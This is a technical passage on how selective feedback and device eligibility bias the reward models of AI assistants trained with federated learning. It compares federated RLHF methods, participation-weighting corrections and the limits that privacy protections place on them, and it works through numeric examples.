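Assumptions narrow the range, and the developer can state each one openly. If satisfaction among the silent users is within 20 points of the 70% among those who answered, the overall share lies between 62% and 78%. If silent users are no more satisfied than those who answered, it lies between 42% and 70%. Even an assumption this mild can be wrong. Dutz and colleagues assumed only that non-participants differed from participants in the direction that the payment groups suggested, and the resulting ranges excluded the true value for all six outcomes.

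It is safer to find out why answers are missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) did this with HIV tests in Malawi, some of which were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. It treated those gaps as unrelated to HIV status, which narrowed the range without any assumption about the other people with missing results. Suppose the developer finds from the app's logs that 120 of the 200 silent users never saw the question because of a random software fault. Of the 380 users who did see it, 210 said they were satisfied and 80 ignored it. Whatever those 80 thought, the share of these 380 users who were satisfied is between 210 / 380 and 290 / 380, or 55% and 76%, so the developer can say that it is more than half.

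## Learning preferences on users' own devices

The corrections described so far require the votes to be on the developer's servers. A developer can instead leave each person's votes on their own device and train the reward model there with federated learning, so that nobody at the company reads the conversations. A person's preferences then affect the model only if they vote and their device is able to train, so the model has both the bias from feedback and the bias from entry conditions.

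### Two filters at once

In the running example, 60% of the million users prefer concise answers, but only 6,000 people vote for concise answers while 12,000 vote for detailed ones. Suppose 80% of the people who prefer concise answers have a device that can train the model, compared with 40% of those who prefer detailed ones. If voters are as likely as the rest of their group to have such a device, the model learns from 4,800 votes for each kind of answer.

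| Devices able to train (concise / detailed) | Votes that reach the model | Share for concise answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 6,000 / 12,000 | 33% |
| 80% / 40% | 4,800 / 4,800 | 50% |
| 40% / 80% | 2,400 / 9,600 | 20% |
| 90% / 30% | 5,400 / 3,600 | 60% |

The chances multiply, as they do across the seven stages at which users drop out, so the errors in the reward model's score gap add. Feedback alone contributes −1.10. In the second row, eligibility adds log(0.8/0.4), or 0.69, which leaves an error of −0.41. In the third row, eligibility subtracts the same amount, and the error grows to −1.79.

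When two biases partly cancel, removing one can make the result worse. If the developer in the second row relaxed the entry conditions until every device could train, the share for concise answers would fall from 50% to 33%, further from the true 60%. An audit of the combined result would show a 10-point error, but not that feedback alone would cause an error of −27 points and eligibility alone one of +15. The developer has to measure each filter separately to know how fixing it would change the result.

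The result also changes if, within a group, the chance that someone votes is linked to whether their device can train. Suppose people who prefer detail vote at a rate of 5% if their device can train and about 1.7% if it can't. Their overall rate is still 3%, but 8,000 of their votes now reach the model instead of 4,800. Among all votes that reach the model, the share for concise answers drops from 50% to 37.5%. People who have new phones and use an assistant all day could create this link.

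### How FedBiscuit works

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two methods for learning preferences on users' devices. The simpler one, FedBis, has four steps.

1. Collecting. A language model gives the user two answers to a question, and the user picks one. The choice stays on the device.
2. Local training. The device trains a selector, a language model that reads a question and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". It sees every pair in both orders, so it can't learn to favour a position. To save effort, the device trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights.
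3. Averaging. The server averages the selectors from the devices in that round and sends out the result. The tests ran for 500 rounds.
4. Labelling. The assistant writes pairs of answers to questions that the server already holds, and the selector picks a winner from each pair. The developer then trains the assistant to make the winners more likely.

The last step discards the size of the majority. If 33% of the votes favour concise answers, the selector learns to assign a concise answer about a 33% chance of beating a detailed one. But the label records only the more likely winner, so the detailed answer wins every such pair. If the votes are split evenly, as in the second row of the table, tiny random differences decide the labels.

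FedBiscuit, the fuller method, trains three or five selectors and lets them vote on each pair. The server periodically sends all the selectors to all the devices, collects each device's prediction errors, and assigns the device to the selector that fits it best, while keeping the groups the same size. If $p_m$ is the weight of device $m$ and $\phi^m$ is the selector it sends back, the new version of its group's selector is

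$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \Big(1 - \sum_m p_m\Big)\,\phi_{\text{old}} + \sum_m p_m\,\phi^m$$

where the sums cover the group's devices in that round. A selector therefore changes little when few of its devices take part.

This approach accommodates disagreement among users but does not correct for users who are missing from training. If a third of the contributors prefer concise answers, equal-sized groups give them one selector out of three, and the other two outvote it. If some groups' devices are rarely available, their selectors get less training but keep an equal vote. Phones that are switched off or away from a charger can't report the errors the server needs to group users.

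The tests did not examine any of this, because the server picked participants at random. For summaries, it drew 5 of 53 hired annotators in each round. For question answering, it drew 10 of 200 simulated users. The researchers created these users by dividing up Reddit questions and treating the number of likes as the preference. The methods improved the assistants. According to an automated judge, one small model's summaries beat human-written ones 67% of the time before training and 87% after it with the best selector. The single selector usually did better than several on summaries. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the annotators having met to agree on standards.

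### Methods for users who disagree

Several methods from 2026 try to serve people with conflicting preferences. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho et al., 2026) introduced FedGD, which trains a shared reward model as a starting point for each user's own model. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim et al., 2026) presented FedVPA-GP, which adjusts one selector to each user's taste.

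*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MoR, which is for models that answer questions about images. Its intended uses are in fields like medicine and finance. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes Par-S²ZPO, which is for devices too weak to train a model in the usual way.

| Method | What the device trains | How the server combines the results | Who takes part |
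|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | An adapter for a selector | Averages within equal-sized groups, whose selectors then vote | 5 of 53 or 10 of 200, at random |
| FedGD | An adapter for a reward model | Averages within each group, then gives the groups equal weight | 5 a round, drawn evenly from the groups |
| FedVPA-GP | A selector with a 32-number summary of the user's taste | Takes a plain average and shares the summaries | 5 of 10, or 10 of 50 or 100, by sampling |
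| MoR | Its own reward model, and a shared router that chooses between reward models | Averages the routers, weighted by number of comparisons | All clients together |
| Par-S²ZPO | Nothing; people compare the current model with a slightly altered one | Adds up one-bit votes on which alteration to keep | Every device at every step |

None of these set-ups makes participation depend on preference. FedGD's tests come closest, because the server can't distinguish a group that rarely takes part from a small group.

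Kim and colleagues simulated 40 users in four groups, who preferred either elementary or PhD-level answers and either humorous or serious ones. With ten users in each group, ordinary federated averaging produced a shared model that was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. After ten more training steps on each user's own ratings, it was right 93% of the time. The researchers attribute the shared model's result to opposite preferences cancelling out, which left a model that could tell the styles apart but favoured neither.

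With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, the shared model favoured the majority, and accuracy after the same ten steps was 62%. Drawing participants evenly from the groups raised it to 92%. However, much of the harm was slower learning, since ordinary averaging reached 91% when the researchers doubled the shared training to 400 rounds.

These results depend on users having plenty of ratings. Each simulated user had about 1,300 comparisons, whereas the Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study gave about half a rating each on average. Someone who never rates has no data on their device for personalising the model. FedGD's advantage over ordinary averaging was also small with 34 real annotators, at 64.4% against 63.0% in a single run.

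Weighting each group equally makes sense for a starting point that every user will adapt. It would be wrong for a shared assistant meant to reflect the population, because concise answers would get 50% of the weight regardless of how many users prefer them.

Koo and colleagues divided their simulated users into two groups, one rating answers for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. They tried splits as uneven as 80% to 20%, and in the uneven ones their method beat FedBiscuit by 12 to 21 percentage points on both qualities. They also tested it on ten users who had not taken part in training. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers on helpfulness 63% of the time for these users and 65% for participants. This is encouraging for people whose phones can't train the model, but the ten users came from the same two groups as the participants, and the model needed their ratings to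 infer their preferences.

The remaining two methods have no clear way to handle clients that don't participate. MoR gives clients with more comparisons more influence over the router, so the router would reflect any imbalance in who gives feedback. Par-S²ZPO assigns each device its own slice of the model, so if a device dropped out, its slice would stay unchanged. It also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which is reasonable for the simulated robots in its tests but not for an assistant's users.

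### Correcting for absent devices during training

Let $F_n(x)$ be the prediction error of model $x$ on the data held by device $n$. The usual goal is to minimise the average of $F_n$ over all $N$ devices. Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, showed that if device $n$ joins each round with probability $p_n$ and its update gets a constant weight $\omega_n$, training minimises a different quantity:

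$$\frac{\sum_n \omega_n\, p_n\, F_n(x)}{\sum_n \omega_n\, p_n}$$

With equal weights, a device that joins twice as often counts twice as much. Weighting each device's updates by the inverse of its participation probability, $\omega_n = 1/p_n$, restores the intended average. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to updates instead of votes.

#### Estimating each device's participation probability

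Nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so Wang and Ji have each device estimate its own weight from the gaps between the rounds it joins. A phone with gaps of 2, 4 and 6 rounds joins a quarter of the time and gets a weight of 4. In their method, FedAU, the server updates the model by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_n \omega_t^n\, \Delta_t^n$$

where $\Delta_t^n$ is the change that device $n$ sends in round $t$, or zero if it is absent, and $\eta$ is the step size. One long gap early in training could produce a wildly large weight, so FedAU splits any gap that reaches a cutoff. With a cutoff of 5, the phone's gaps become 2, 4, 5 and 1, and its weight falls to 3. A low cutoff makes the weights steadier but more biased, the same trade-off as in clipping.

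Wang and Ji prove that FedAU converges to an optimal solution of the intended objective, given enough rounds and suitable choices of step size and cutoff. The most important conditions are that every device takes part sometimes and that each weight comes only from earlier rounds, so that the weight doesn't depend on the update it multiplies.

Even complete success would correct for only one of the two filters, because $F_n$ covers only the ratings that the user chose to give. Suppose the percentages in the 80%/40% case are the share of rounds each device can join. FedAU would then move the share for concise answers from 50% back to 33%. If they are instead the percentage of devices that can always train, and the rest never can, the share for concise answers would stay at 50%.

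FedAU also needs devices to take part more often than phones usually do. In the Japanese keyboard training that Daly and colleagues describe, participating phones contributed 2.3 times on average in 3,000 rounds. With a cutoff of 50, a phone that joins one round in 1,000 would get an average weight of 48.8, and one that joins one round in 3,000 would get 49.6. The second should count three times as much as the first but would count less than 2% more. Raising the cutoff to several thousand rounds wouldn't help, because each phone would make its first contribution at the starting weight of 1, and many would never make another. FedAU therefore seems better suited to hundreds of devices that return regularly than to millions that rarely do.

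#### Reusing old updates

Another approach uses the last update from each absent device. *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (2021) proposes *Memory-augmented Impatient Federated Averaging*, or MIFA. Like the remedy that Chang and colleagues proposed for asynchronous training, MIFA has the server store every device's latest update and average them all. It doesn't estimate any probabilities, so it can handle devices whose availability changes over time.

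*Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that MIFA converged faster than ordinary averaging and two sampling corrections in image tests with 100 devices, each of which held only two kinds of image. However, the server has nothing to reuse from a device until that device has taken part once.

Storage is a smaller obstacle for preferences than for whole models. Koo and colleagues put the size of an adapter at a few megabytes, so storing one for each of a million users would take a few terabytes. But the server would have to keep an individual record of what each person's device had learned from their ratings.

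#### Choosing devices for speed

*Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 15 methods for choosing devices, many of which favour devices that are fast or whose updates would change the model most. One method deliberately accepts some bias in return for faster training. A developer who used such a method to learn preferences would add a third filter to the first two.

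### Why q-FedAvg helped less with realistic phones

q-FedAvg favours devices on which the model does badly, to make accuracy more even between users. In the simulation with records from 136,000 phones, it did this less well when phones were available only some of the time, as real ones are. Yang and colleagues suspected that the cause was bias in which phones the server could choose, but their full results complicate that explanation.

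| Task and availability | Variance with ordinary averaging | Variance with q-FedAvg | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, ideal | 213 | 157 | 26.3% |
| Handwriting, realistic | 203 | 159 | 21.7% |
| Keyboard text, ideal | 19 | 17 | 10.5% |
| Keyboard text, realistic | 16.2 | 15.6 | 3.7% |

On handwriting, q-FedAvg had nearly the same variance in both settings. The reduction shrank mainly because ordinary averaging had less variance under realistic conditions. On keyboard text, the variance under q-FedAvg was lower with realistic phones, but average accuracy also fell, from 7.8% to 7.5%, and users can differ less when the model does worse for everybody. The experiment also assigned availability to users at random, so it couldn't test what happens when the missing people want something different.

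q-FedAvg is a doubtful remedy because it gives more weight to participating devices that the model fits badly, regardless of how many similar devices are missing. In the running example, it would push the model towards concise answers because voters who prefer them are the minority among contributors, and this happens to be the right direction. If those voters were overrepresented instead, q-FedAvg would still push towards whoever disagreed with the model, including people who rate carelessly.

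FedProx, which lets slow devices do less work instead of dropping them, has a similar gap in participation. In the same simulation, only 51.3% of devices had taken part in training when the model reached its target accuracy.

### What the server is not supposed to know

Most of these corrections require recognising a device when it returns, which privacy protections make harder. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) explains that Google's server checks each phone's integrity with a token that contains no device identifier. The server discards the token and the phone's internet address before combining updates, and keeps no log of individual updates. With secure aggregation, it can't read individual updates.

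A server like this can't count how often a phone takes part, so it can't calculate that phone's weight. It also can't run MIFA, which depends on storing individual updates. FedBiscuit's grouping requires each device's errors under every selector, and FedVPA-GP's server sorts devices by their taste summaries. Those summaries are only 256 bytes, but they describe what one person likes, which federated learning is supposed to keep on the device. MoR originally had clients upload their reward models to the server. In the May 2026 version of *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, the reward models stay with the clients, and the server works with a public dataset.

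FedAU avoids the conflict because each phone calculates its own weight and multiplies its update by that weight before encrypting the result. The server can read only the weighted sum, so it can't check the individual weights, and a faulty or compromised phone could give its own update a large weight.

Weighting by group needs less information. Phones could report their country and model, and the server could compute a separate secure sum for each group, then average the results, weighting each group by its true size. Each group would have to be large enough to hide its members, so the server couldn't use the fine divisions that make post-stratification more believable.

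### Private training without random sampling

Google also uses differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what the finished model can reveal about any one person. The usual method needs less noise if the server picks phones uniformly at random, because an outsider then can't tell who was in any given round. Google can't pick phones this way because they must meet its entry conditions to take part.

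Xu and colleagues used an algorithm called DP-FTRL instead. It works in three steps.

1. Each phone shrinks its update if the update's overall size exceeds a limit $C$, so that no phone can move the model far.
2. The server keeps a running total of all updates since training began, and adds noise in proportion to $C$. It arranges the updates in a tree of partial sums, each with its own noise. Over 1,024 rounds, any one update enters only 11 of these sums.
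3. The wait between a phone's turns limits how many times one person's data can enter the total.

The guarantee depends on the amount of noise, the number of rounds, how often one phone can join and how far apart its turns are, but not on how the server chose the phones. It therefore holds even if every participant charges their phone at midnight.

This is also why the guarantee does not correct bias. Differential privacy ensures that the model would be much the same with or without any one person, and a model trained entirely on people who prefer detailed answers can meet that condition. If a developer added noise with a typical size of 100 to each of the two vote counts in the example, the share for concise answers would usually move by less than a percentage point, and it would be as likely to fall as to rise.

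The limit on repeat turns does spread participation among phones that can train. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model trained on more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds. Each phone was allowed at most two turns, so at least 12 million different phones took part.

Strong privacy also makes weighting harder. Suppose the limit $C$ is 5, the value that Xu and colleagues settled on for British English, and a phone from an underrepresented group has an update of size 3 and a weight of 4. The weighted update has size 12, so the phone shrinks it to 5, and the effective weight is 1.7 instead of 4. Raising the limit to 20 would preserve the full weight for any update within the original limit, but it would require four times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee. A weight of 10,000, like those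 for the five voters on the old version of the app, would be impractical.

Strong privacy is harder to achieve for small groups. Google estimated that it had 0.83 million phones in its European Portuguese population and 16.6 million in its Brazilian Portuguese one. In the 2023 models, a phone in Portugal could take part up to eight times in 530 rounds, while one in Brazil could take part up to three times in 3,600. Xu and colleagues report a measure of privacy loss, where lower is better, of 1.86 for Portugal's model and 0.45 for Brazil's. A developer who trained a separate reward model for each underrepresented group would face the same problem, with far fewer people in each group than Google had in Portugal.

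Trusted hardware could ease the conflict between protecting privacy and correcting for participation bias. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* raised the possibility of sending raw data to an isolated program whose code outsiders could inspect, and Google has since built such a system for some keyboard models. The program could in principle count each person's ratings, compare groups and apply weights without showing the company any of this data. But it would still need preferences from people who don't volunteer them.
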